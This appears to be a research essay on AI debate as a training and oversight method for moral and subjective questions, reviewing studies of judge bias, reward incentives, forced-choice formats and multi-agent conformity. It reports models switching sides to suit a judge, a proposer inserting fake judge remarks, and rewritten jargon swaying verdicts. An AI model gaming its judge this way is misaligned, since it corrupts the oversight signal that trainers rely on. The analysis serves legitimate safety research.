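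Correcting a claim also tends to take longer than making it. Suppose each debater has 300 words, and Alice uses hers for 20 short claims, six of them false. If Bob needs 50 words to refute each false claim, he has none left to make his own case. He could refute two and say that the rest are no better, but the judge would have to take his word for it. This is less of a problem in recursive debate, where Bob needs to expose only one false claim, than in three-round debates like those about COVID-19.

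A trainer could also warn judges that the debaters are trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by about seven points out of 100, while only labelling it as AI made no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings cut persuasion roughly in half. But in *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the model would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory were persuaded about as much as everyone else. Warnings may also add little in a debate, because the judges already know that both sides want to win. If a warning made judges distrust everything, they would be harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

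A fairly simple experiment would test the objection directly. Within equal word limits, one debater would make many brief claims and the other a few properly supported ones. Each would defend the correct answer half the time. If judges favoured the longer list even when it supported the wrong answer, an equally able opponent would not be enough to prevent this. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters the same instructions, so they could not separate the effect of making more claims from the effect of being right.

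### When the facts run out

Experts can check a claim about COVID-19 against trials, and a debater can cite those trials, but political propositions often combine such factual claims with values. Suppose Alice defends animal research by correctly listing 12 medical treatments that depended on it. A judge might be persuaded without considering whether it is acceptable to make animals suffer for the benefit of people, which is the premise that philosophers dispute. A penalty for false claims would not apply to Alice, because everything on her list is true. Her opponent, Bob, would have to point out that the list does not address the disputed premise, and the judge would have to take that into account.

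A debater has few facts to cite about Addition but could still make many arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list is more likely to include the point that appeals to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. All three could apply to thought experiments as well as statistics. A model could produce a dozen cases in which adding happy people seems good, and a judge might be impressed by the number even though all the cases rely on the same intuition.

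*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) is closer to philosophy than the policy studies are. People talked to a model that reasoned either as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, or as a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The researchers measured people's own leanings towards each view and their support for 11 new local policies. If the utilitarian model moved people further, the attitude change alone would not show whether this was because utilitarianism is true, because it is easier to explain in a chat, or because its arguments sounded more precise.

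A debate between the two models would not settle which explanation is right either. If the models were equally persuasive, their arguments might cancel out and leave most judges with their original opinions. In the COVID-19 debates, judges kept their original answer about three quarters of the time, even though there was evidence to settle the question. If that happened on a question like Addition, training would mostly reward whichever view was already popular.

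## Model debates on moral and other subjective questions

The questions in the COVID-19 experiment had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how many judges moved towards the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on subjective questions, where that measure was unavailable. Several of them later ran the study of supersonic aircraft and other scientific claims.

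Carro and colleagues wanted to test the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In experiments with an answer key, the debater with the wrong answer counts as the liar, even if it would have given that answer anyway. Carro and colleagues instead count a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief, so they first had to find out what each model believed.

### Measuring prior stances

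The researchers collected 300 questions. Most were short moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 were opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and had to take a side. Each model's most common answer became its prior stance. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed sides, which left 145.

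They also measured how much each model's answers varied across six attempts at the same question, using the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that chose each side or refused to choose. The entropy is 0 if all six answers agree, 0.45 if one differs from the other five, and about 1.10 if the answers divide evenly among the three options. The models' averages were between 0.011 and 0.021. If these averages cover the 145 remaining questions, each model gave mixed answers to about three to five of them.

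The filter probably removed many of the hardest questions, because a model is likely to waver on them. The remaining questions include whether a judge should take a large bribe and whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, which hardly anyone would call open questions. Others are harder, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation, and pay for the supplies, when the patient's insurance won't cover it. But the results are weaker evidence about questions on which careful people disagree, like the Repugnant Conclusion, than the word "subjective" suggests.

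### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy session, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend. They told it that its goal was to convince a judge, whom they described as someone who would probably disagree with its prior stance. For example, if a model had put duty above revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

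All four models abandoned their prior stance much more often when they read such a description than when they didn't (p < 0.0001 in both formats). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent did not consistently make models less likely to switch.

The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and never played these characters. The experiment therefore shows that models will change sides to suit a judge, but not that doing so wins debates. In debate training, the judge's leanings would be real, and a model could learn them from the verdicts without being given a description of the judge.

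### Win rates and the second speaker

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's turn before replying. Every pair of models debated every question twice. In the simultaneous format, the models swapped sides for the second debate, and the judge also read each debate with the order of the speeches reversed. A model's win rate is the share of verdicts in its favour, averaged over both sides so that no model benefits from arguing an easier side.

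Carro and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A model with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The ratings are those that best predicted the results. In simultaneous debates, they were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini corresponds to a predicted win rate of 76% for o3, and its measured win rate was 80%.

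In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker. For each pair of models, the researchers counted the second speaker's wins in 290 debates. An unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and 163 or more only about 2% of the time. The count was far above chance for every pair except o3 and Gemini. The second speaker can answer each point immediately and also has the last word, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

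*When Order Matters* (2026) found that in discussions between one strong model and two weak ones, the strong model had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Carro and colleagues (2026) avoided order effects by using only simultaneous debates.

### Better arguments for the losing side

The researchers tested whether prior stances mattered by treating each model as two players, one defending its prior stance and one opposing it, and giving each a separate Elo rating. All four models had higher ratings and won more often in consultancy when they defended their prior stance.

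The researchers then took arguments that the same model had written for and against its prior stance on the same question, and asked GPT-5-chat to compare them without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the prior stance on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, rating the argument for the prior stance as less attacking about 54% of the time.

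So another model rated the models' arguments as better when they argued for the side on which they were less likely to win. Carro and colleagues tentatively compare this to human liars, who have to work harder and often tell longer, more elaborate stories. The researchers are unsure whether this applies to AI models.

A simpler explanation is that the two evaluators had different tasks. GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments on specific qualities, while Haiku chose which stance was right. If Haiku already favored a stance, it could choose that stance even when the other side argued better.

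Haiku's verdicts fit this explanation. On a typical question, it chose the same side in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, 85.9% of sequential debates and 77.7% of consultancies, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a substantial effect.

The number of ties also supports this. Six pairs of models and 145 questions make 870 match-ups, but the significance tests for simultaneous debates used only the 185 results left after removing ties. Neither model won most match-ups, presumably because the same side won whichever model defended it.

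### Is it harder to argue for what one disbelieves?

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference in ratings could appear even if every model argued both sides equally well.

The four models often had the same prior stance. For example, whenever keeping a promise meant breaking the law, they chose to obey the law. Suppose all four models and the judge shared a prior stance on every question, and the judge picked it 84.5% of the time regardless of which model defended it. Every model would then win 84.5% of its debates when defending that stance and 15.5% when opposing it. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 295 points between defending and opposing, even if the models argued equally well on both sides.

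A better test would compare models that disagree. Suppose one model's prior stance supports using pigs in medical experiments, another's opposes it, and both debate the same third model on each side. The first wins 70% of its debates when arguing for the experiments and 40% when arguing against them. The second wins 60% and 50%. Both do better when arguing for the experiments, so the judge leans that way, and both win 55% overall, so they are equally skilled. But each does ten points better than the other on the side that matches its prior stance, which the judge's leaning could not explain.

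It is also uncertain whether a stable answer amounts to a belief. The researchers concede that their way of measuring beliefs is fairly weak. Many of the scenarios ask "Do you…?" about something wrong, so a model that tends to answer "no" could appear to have firm moral views. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models ranked dilemmas in much the same order without the yes/no format. This suggests that the answers reflect more than a preference for one word, but the underlying stance could still come from what the model's developers chose to reward.

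Even if debaters are more persuasive when they are sincere, debate would not necessarily favor true answers. If training had given a model a mistaken moral view, the model would be most persuasive when defending that view.

### What a shared bias rewards

Suppose earlier training has inclined both debaters and the judge to say that world Z, with its huge population of lives barely worth living, is not better than world A. When Alice and Bob give different answers, the judge sides with whoever says this 85% of the time. When they give the same answer, each wins half the time. Alice's average reward is then:

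| | Bob says Z is better | Bob says Z is not better |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says Z is better | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Alice says Z is not better | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Alice gains 0.35 by saying that Z is not better, whatever Bob says. The same is true for Bob, so training pushes both towards that answer. Once they agree, each has an average reward of 0.50, and the trainer would see the same numbers whether the answer was true or false.

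A good argument for Z might not change this. Suppose Alice finds one that raises her chance of winning from 15% to 35%. She still does better by agreeing with Bob and winning half the time, so she learns in training to drop the argument. She would gain from using it only if it won more than half of the debates against Bob's best reply. The quality ratings suggest models can write good arguments against a stance they share, so the main obstacle may be the judge.

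With a proposer and a critic, the bias can look like progress. A proposer that starts by giving each answer half the time has an average reward of 0.50. As it learns to always say that Z is not better, its reward rises to 0.85, whether or not that is true.

The trainer could remove the incentive by assigning the sides at random. Each debater would then defend the unpopular answer half the time and could gain only by arguing better. But this would not train the model to choose an answer.

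In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate sometimes strengthened the judge's bias instead of weakening it. After reading a debate, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the view they had been instructed to hold, whether it was true or false, although they may only have been playing their role.

Adding judges does little to reduce error if they make the same mistakes. On questions with known answers, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges that were copies of the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging nine judges removes about as much random error as averaging 1.05 independent judges. The correlations were lower for MiniMax models (0.66 to 0.71), but mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

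### Measuring a judge without an answer key

Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers could measure bias and fairness instead of accuracy on subjective questions. Another approach is to measure how much verdicts depend on things that should not affect them.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both parties in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which at least one judge had dissented, so experts had disagreed about the answer. Twenty judge set-ups then decided between arguments by different models.

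Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen party. If the advocate's identity made no difference to a judge, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability by two advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins in n trials against each other. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, persuadability is 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won.

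Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether stronger advocates won by finding points that weaker ones had missed. They gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. Persuadability changed little for most of the larger judge models. This suggests that presentation mattered more than missed points, though a stronger advocate may make better use of the same summary.

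Suttle and Lillis point out that a low score is not necessarily good. A judge may resist a skilled advocate because it has analysed the case, or because it can't tell good arguments from bad and decides on some irrelevant basis, such as which party's argument came first. After further trials that changed the order of the arguments or presented only one side, they concluded that the second explanation probably applied to some judges. Similarly, Haiku's consistency in the moral debates could reflect sound moral judgement or a bias towards certain conclusions.

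A trainer could also change the style of one side's argument and see whether the verdict changes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people who read debates about detective puzzles. A model rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to emphasize information that readers had seen early on. Sometimes it rewrote the case against the culprit and sometimes the case against an innocent suspect.

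Overall, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it. The four techniques had similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges.

The puzzles had known solutions, but the 8.6-point figure doesn't depend on them. A trainer could therefore test a judge by adding empty jargon to Alice's case for Addition in some debates and to Bob's case against it in others. If the judge favoured whichever side had the jargon, the judge would be making a mistake whether or not Addition is true. But a judge who always favoured Bob's conclusion would pass this test, because the jargon wouldn't change the verdict.

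## Two-sided debate on questions with more than two defensible answers

In the moral debates, every question came with two answers, and the models and the judge had to pick one. That works if one of the two is right, but for some questions neither answer is right.

Suppose two models debate whether the largest prime number is odd or even. Both answers are wrong, because the question presupposes a largest prime and there are infinitely many primes. But the model that says "odd" would probably win before a judge who knew little mathematics, because it has the strong argument that every prime above 2 is odd.

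Two answers can also both be false when nothing is wrong with the question. Suppose Alice says we should rank outcomes by total welfare and Bob says by average welfare. Bob can object that her view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and she can object that his sometimes favours adding a miserable person over adding many happy ones. A judge who found both objections decisive would still have to name a winner. The judge should suspend judgement when one answer is right but nobody has any reason to prefer it, as with whether the number of stars in our galaxy is odd or even.

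A yes-or-no question is safer, because "no" covers everything except "yes". But when Bob denies that world Z is better than world A, he might mean that Z is worse, that the two are equally good, or that nobody can compare them. If he wins, the trainer doesn't know which of these the judge believes.

### What a forced choice rewards

Suppose that after a debate the judge gives a 35% probability to answer A, 25% to answer B and 40% to "the question is confused", but the rules allow only a vote for A or B. A judge that always picks the likelier of the two will vote for A, giving it a reward of 1. If the judge instead votes several times in proportion to the probabilities, each answer's reward is its share of the votes, about 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. Either way, training makes the model more likely to answer A, which is probably not right by the judge's own estimate. The reward doesn't show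 the trainer that the judge gave 40% to "the question is confused".

The debaters also have no reason to explain what is wrong with the question. Suppose one of them makes an excellent argument that raises the judge's probability that the question is confused from 40% to 80%, and A and B shrink in proportion, to about 12% and 8%. The rewards are still 0.58 and 0.42, so a model trained this way would not learn to make objections that weaken both answers equally.

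### How often philosophers decline the listed answers

That judge is invented, but *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) gives figures for real experts. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Each respondent answered 50 to 100 multiple-choice questions. Instead of picking one listed answer, they could accept a combination, write in an alternative, say they were undecided, or say the question was too unclear or had no fact of the matter.

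One question was about time. A-theorists think that one moment is objectively the present, and B-theorists think that "now" only marks the speaker's place in time, as "here" marks a place in space. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 36% of respondents chose only the B-theory, 25% chose only the A-theory and 39% gave another response. This is nearly the same split as the invented judge's, except that the 39% includes people who were undecided or accepted both theories.

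Philosophers were even less willing to choose on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Only 28% put the chance of heads at one third and 19% at one half. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, reports that 40% were undecided, 8% found the question too unclear and 3% thought there was no fact of the matter. In the higher-ranked departments that the commentary concentrates on, 40% of the 70 epistemologists who answered were also undecided, but only three of the 13 decision theorists were. A debate between one third and one half would force the judge to choose an answer that only a minority of philosophers accept.

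In normative ethics, the problem is more often that philosophers accept several answers. The survey options were deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, which bases ethics on good character. About 16% of respondents accepted a combination, and 31 people wrote in some form of pluralism. Virtue ethics was the most popular option, with 37% accepting it or leaning towards it, alone or with another view. A debate between utilitarianism and deontology, the two views in the experiment with morally programmed models, would leave out virtue ethics.

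On free will, most philosophers chose one of the listed answers. PhilPapers' *Free will* shows that 2.2% accepted a combination, 2.6% accepted an alternative view and 4.6% were undecided. Another 2.5% found the question too unclear, and 1% said there was no fact of the matter.

Few philosophers reject these questions outright. Even on whether a person would survive if a digital copy replaced their brain, which looks like a good candidate for a merely verbal dispute, only 5% called the question too unclear to answer and 4% said there is no fact of the matter. A judge who thought like the average philosopher would rarely assign a 40% chance to a question being confused. Undecided and mixed views are much more common, and a choice between A and B excludes those too.

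The figures may understate how often philosophers would reject the choice. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers agree that their listed answers were often "neither exclusive nor exhaustive", and say that some respondents didn't notice the options for combined and alternative answers. The survey's response rate was also only 23%, and philosophers who think such questions are confused may be less inclined to answer 100 of them.

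### Other formats and their incentives

A trainer could change the rules so that "the question is confused" can win. The table shows several formats applied to the judge with probabilities of 35%, 25% and 40%, assuming that votes follow those probabilities, divided among the available answers.

| Format | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for "confused" | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed sides | 0.58 | 0.42 | Not allowed | Ignore faults that both answers share |
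| Two fixed sides, with draws | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not allowed | Muddle a debate one is losing |
| One proposal against a critic | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Propose something too vague to attack |
| Free choice, against an opponent who says A | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 | Say what the judge already thinks |
| Three debaters | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Leave the criticism to others |
| Credences, with all the weight on one answer | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 | Hedge |

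Allowing draws helps least. If the judge calls a draw whenever the question seems confused, and each debater then gets half a point, A still earns more than B. The trainer also can't tell from a draw whether the judge found the question confused, the arguments balanced or both answers false. A debater who expects to win only 30% of the time would score higher by confusing the judge into a draw. Draws didn't help in DeepMind's preliminary runs either.

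When one model proposes an answer and another criticizes it, the proposer can answer that the question is confused. In the example, this setup rewards the right response, but only because the reward is a share of the votes. If the judge instead rejected every answer that was less than 50% likely, all three answers would fail every time and the proposer would learn nothing. The proposer could also get a higher reward by making a weaker claim. "Either A is right or the question is confused" would get a reward of 0.75, and adding B would raise it to 1. The judge therefore has to reward answers for being informative as well as true, as in the instruction to pick "the most useful true thing".

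Irving and colleagues say that AI debate has an advantage over courtrooms and debating contests because debaters can choose their positions freely. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues considered debaters who had chosen their side, but only from two listed answers. If debaters in the example could choose any answer, "confused" would earn more than A or B whatever the opponent said, so both would end up choosing it. However, its advantage over A is only about 0.03, and a small bias in the judge could make A earn more.

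A debater free to choose any answer can also claim that nobody can settle the question, and Irving and colleagues use a board game to show how an opponent could test that claim. Suppose Alice says that perfect play would take too long to work out in a debate of 100 moves. They then play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong. Otherwise her claim stands. This test works because the rules determine when somebody has won. In a debate about Sleeping Beauty, Alice could always delay with another objection, and the judge would have to decide whether it was good enough to keep the question open.

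Three debaters could defend A, B and "confused" separately, but the result would then depend on how the trainer divided up the positions. Suppose a fourth debater joined, and two debaters argued for "confused", each for a different reason. If they evenly split the 40% that "confused" would otherwise get, each would get 20% and A would win with 35%.

Credences keep more of the judge's opinion. The judge and each debater could divide 100% among the three answers, and a debater could score 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between its figures and the judge's. Suppose the judge gives A 35% and the other two answers 25% and 40%. A debater who put everything on A would score 1 − (0.65² + 0.25² + 0.40²), or about 0.36, and one who matched the judge exactly would score 1. But a debater who knew nothing and gave each answer a third would score 0.99, so knowing more would hardly raise its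 score. Scoring against the judge also teaches a model to predict the judge's uncertainty, which may be far from what the arguments justify.

Irving and colleagues suggest a more limited use of credences, for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. Each debater would state its confidence in every point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence. A debater could then offer a thought experiment as slight evidence without losing the debate when the opponent found a reply. On a philosophical question, though, the judge has only their own opinion to go on when deciding how much confidence was justified.

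### Debates in which positions can change

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a debate format with revisable positions in *LLM-judged policy debates* (2026). He thinks that language models asked directly about a policy usually repeat the conventional wisdom, even though they can also report the expert findings that conflict with it, and that a debate could make them address the conflict.

Two debaters and a model acting as judge each first write a position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. The debaters then submit analyses of up to about 2,000 words that cite expert work, and the judge replies with its own analysis and a new position. This cycle runs three times, and the debaters can restate their positions in the later cycles. The judge's last position is the verdict. Hanson expects this verdict to depend less on conventional wisdom and more on how the expert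 findings bear on the policy.

The revisions would show how far each argument moved the judge, and a score can express more than a vote. But a single score doesn't show whether the judge is unsure between A and B or doubts that the question makes sense. If 100 means A and 0 means B, the judge in the example might report 58 after ignoring the 40%, or 55 after splitting it evenly. A judge who thought the question made perfect sense and the evidence slightly favoured A could report the same numbers.

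Hanson gives no rule for rewarding the debaters. People who only wanted a verdict could use his format without one, but a trainer would have to add one. Rewarding a debater for moving the judge's score would encourage the one-sided persuasion that the experiments on political opinions measured. If debaters were instead rewarded for ending with a position close to the judge's, both would have a reason to give way even if they hadn't heard a good argument.

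Letting debaters change position may also make lying easier. Irving and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, which two debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other was a liar. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and so could adapt its story, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. It is reasonable to change position after a good objection, but a rule that allows this also helps a debater who keeps changing its story. The judge could ask each debater which argument prompted a revision, which would at least make unexplained changes visible.

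Hanson adds that the participants could agree on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and train the judge to use it. This may be reasonable for a narrow policy question, but in population ethics, choosing the framework would settle most of the dispute before the debate began. A reader of the proposal also worried that language models are so easy to manipulate that the debaters would compete to find phrases that trick the judge. DeepMind's proposer learned a similar tactic, inserting fake remarks from the judge.

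### Looking for agreement

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, is designed to produce a statement that a group can accept, rather than to pick a winner. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. For each group, one language model drafted several statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined those rankings to choose a draft, the members criticised it, and the first model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

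This avoids the forced choice, because a statement can mention several views or say that the question needs rewording. But it rewards a model for finding words that few people object to. In the debate about worlds A and Z, nearly everyone could accept that the welfare of future people matters and that very large numbers are hard to imagine. Neither point helps decide whether Addition is true, so a debater would get no reward for making either and would have to find the premise people disagree about. A citizens' assembly may well want the agreed statement, but a trainer who wants better philosophical arguments needs someone to look for the disagreement. A model trained on predicted approval could also learn to exploit errors in the predictions, just as a debater can exploit a judge.

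Research on pluralistic alignment studies how a model should respond when the people it serves have different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes an "Overton pluralistic" model, which presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable model, which answers from a particular perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic model, which gives each answer as often as some population would. If the 35%, 25% and 40% were shares of a population, the distributional model would give answer A 35% of the time, while the Overton model would explain all three views every time. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) surveyed Americans on whether models' answers represented their views, and found that all the models it tested fell well short of representing everyone.

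A debate could help decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. The proposer would list the defensible answers to a question, and the critic would win by naming a good answer that was missing or showing that a listed one was indefensible. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, the critic could object to a list that left out the view that the question is unclear. This would train a model to identify the defensible answers without having to choose between them.

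### The case for keeping two debaters

Two debaters have a stronger incentive to criticise each other than three do. Suppose the debaters defending answers A, B and C have 35%, 25% and 40% of the judge's votes, and A's debater uses half of its words to refute B. B's share falls to 5%, and the other two debaters split the lost 20 points in proportion to their existing shares. A's debater gains about 9 points, while C's debater gains about 11 without having criticised B. With only two debaters, every vote that one loses goes to the other, so a good refutation always benefits the debater who makes it.

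The rewards are also easier to understand with two debaters. If there were three, two might do best by joining forces against the strongest, whether or not it was right. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing one serious flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. In ordinary competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving arguments unanswered, which encourages the long lists of claims that swayed people in the persuasion experiments.

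Two debaters can argue about a question with more than two possible answers. The experiment with handwritten digits had two debaters and ten possible answers, and it worked because one debater always defended the right digit. On an open question, one debater could propose any answer and the other could criticise any part of it. This would keep the incentive to criticise without forcing anyone to choose between two preset answers. Either debater could also say that the question is confused.

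Trainers could test whether models learn to point out false presuppositions, because some questions can be shown to be confused. They could mix questions like the one about the largest prime into a set of ordinary mathematics problems, train one model with two fixed answers and another with a free choice of answers, and measure how often each model points out the false presupposition. They would also need to count how often each model rejects a good question, since a model that called every question confused would score very well on the first measure.

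## Group discussion among models on moral dilemmas

When several language models discuss a question, each gives an answer, reads what the others wrote and may change its answer. There is usually no judge or reward. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", but it differs from debate training because the models don't have to keep defending a side and aren't rewarded for exposing each other's mistakes.

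A discussion can still shape a model if the trainer treats the agreed answer as correct. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), several copies of a model answer a question, read summaries of one another's answers and answer again. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the responses that match the last round's majority answer. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues instead trained models to prefer the majority's reasoning to the minority's, and reported large gains on mathematics problems. Neither method needs an answer key, so a trainer could apply both to moral questions, where nobody could check whether the majority was right.

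### Assigning blame in everyday dilemmas

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas are the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models had five possible verdicts: the poster was at fault, the poster was not at fault, everyone was at fault, nobody was at fault, or more information was needed.

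In the simultaneous format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's verdict and reasons, and answered again, for up to four rounds. They were instructed to prioritize finding the correct verdict and not to change a verdict just to reach agreement. They agreed immediately on between half and two thirds of the posts.

| Pair | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|
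| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient. It cleared the poster in about 80% of its first verdicts, while Gemini cleared the poster in about half and blamed them in a third. GPT-4.1 and Gemini first disagreed and then reached agreement on 290 posts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six, so at least 284 of those agreements matched its first verdict. Training on these agreed verdicts would mostly teach a model GPT-4.1's leniency towards the poster. GPT-4.1 may have had better reasons, or it may just have been less likely to change its verdict, whatever the arguments.

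Gemini cleared the poster about 27% of the time when it judged the posts on its own, and about 51% of the time in the first round of a debate, before it had seen any other model's verdict. The debate instructions were therefore enough to change many of its verdicts.

GPT-4.1 also appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values in each explanation, and measured similarity as the number of values two explanations shared divided by the number of distinct values across the two. Two lists of five with three values in common would score 3/7, or 0.43. Similarity averaged 0.40 to 0.48 when two models agreed on the verdict and 0.25 to 0.30 when they disagreed. In discussions that started with disagreement and ended with agreement, similarity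 rose by 30% to 60%. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values when they changed their verdicts.

This may not be persuasion by reasons, even though it looks like it. A model that changes its verdict for any other cause still has to justify the new one, and would probably cite the values that support it. One could test this by showing a model the other's verdict without the explanation. If it still changed its verdict and cited the same values as when it saw the explanation, the other model's reasons would not have been needed.

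### Answering in turn

In the round-robin format, the second model reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it on nearly 90% of posts, even though GPT-4.1 hardly ever abandoned a verdict it had already given. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed on only 40%.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model in which each possible verdict has a score:

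θ + φ + αs + βp + γw.

Here θ reflects how often the model gives that verdict in general, and φ reflects how well the verdict suits the post. The term s is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, p is the number of times the verdict appeared in earlier rounds, and w is the number of models that have already given it in the current round. The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score.

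Suppose a model would otherwise give a certain verdict 30% of the time, and another model has just given that verdict. The estimates of γ imply that the probability rises to about 80% for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Gemini, but only to 31% for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, became less likely to give a verdict it had just read, and its probability would fall to about 18%. Conformity therefore varies between models. These estimates come from a single run of each discussion, and all the main models are now old.

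Speaking order could also affect what a whole group decided. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, groups of three cleared the poster on over 70% of posts, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence. Their early attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but the difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks.

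To check for effects of speaking order, a trainer would have to rerun each discussion in every order. Rearranging a finished transcript would not be enough because, as *When Order Matters* explains, the order also affects what later speakers write.

### Harm for the greater good

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss classic moral dilemmas. Some were personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups of two or three copies. Each group discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus, and then each copy gave a private final rating.

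Groups rated the harm in personal dilemmas as more acceptable than single models did. The shift was 0.594 on a log-odds scale, so if 30% of solo ratings for a dilemma were 5 or higher, about 44% of group ratings would be. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

Human groups also tend to become more utilitarian. A recent study of people attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that the pattern varied between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences, but this result was barely significant. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, contrary to utilitarianism.

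The sample discussion shows how a rating can drift. In the dilemma, a wartime doctor who performs lethal experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. The first copy rates choosing a child as 2, and the next four ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 5. The first message already mentions that the parent is acting under duress and could save one child. Later messages praise the previous speaker and mostly put more weight on the same points, and none argues for going back to 2. One adds that the choice could be an act of "moral resilience".

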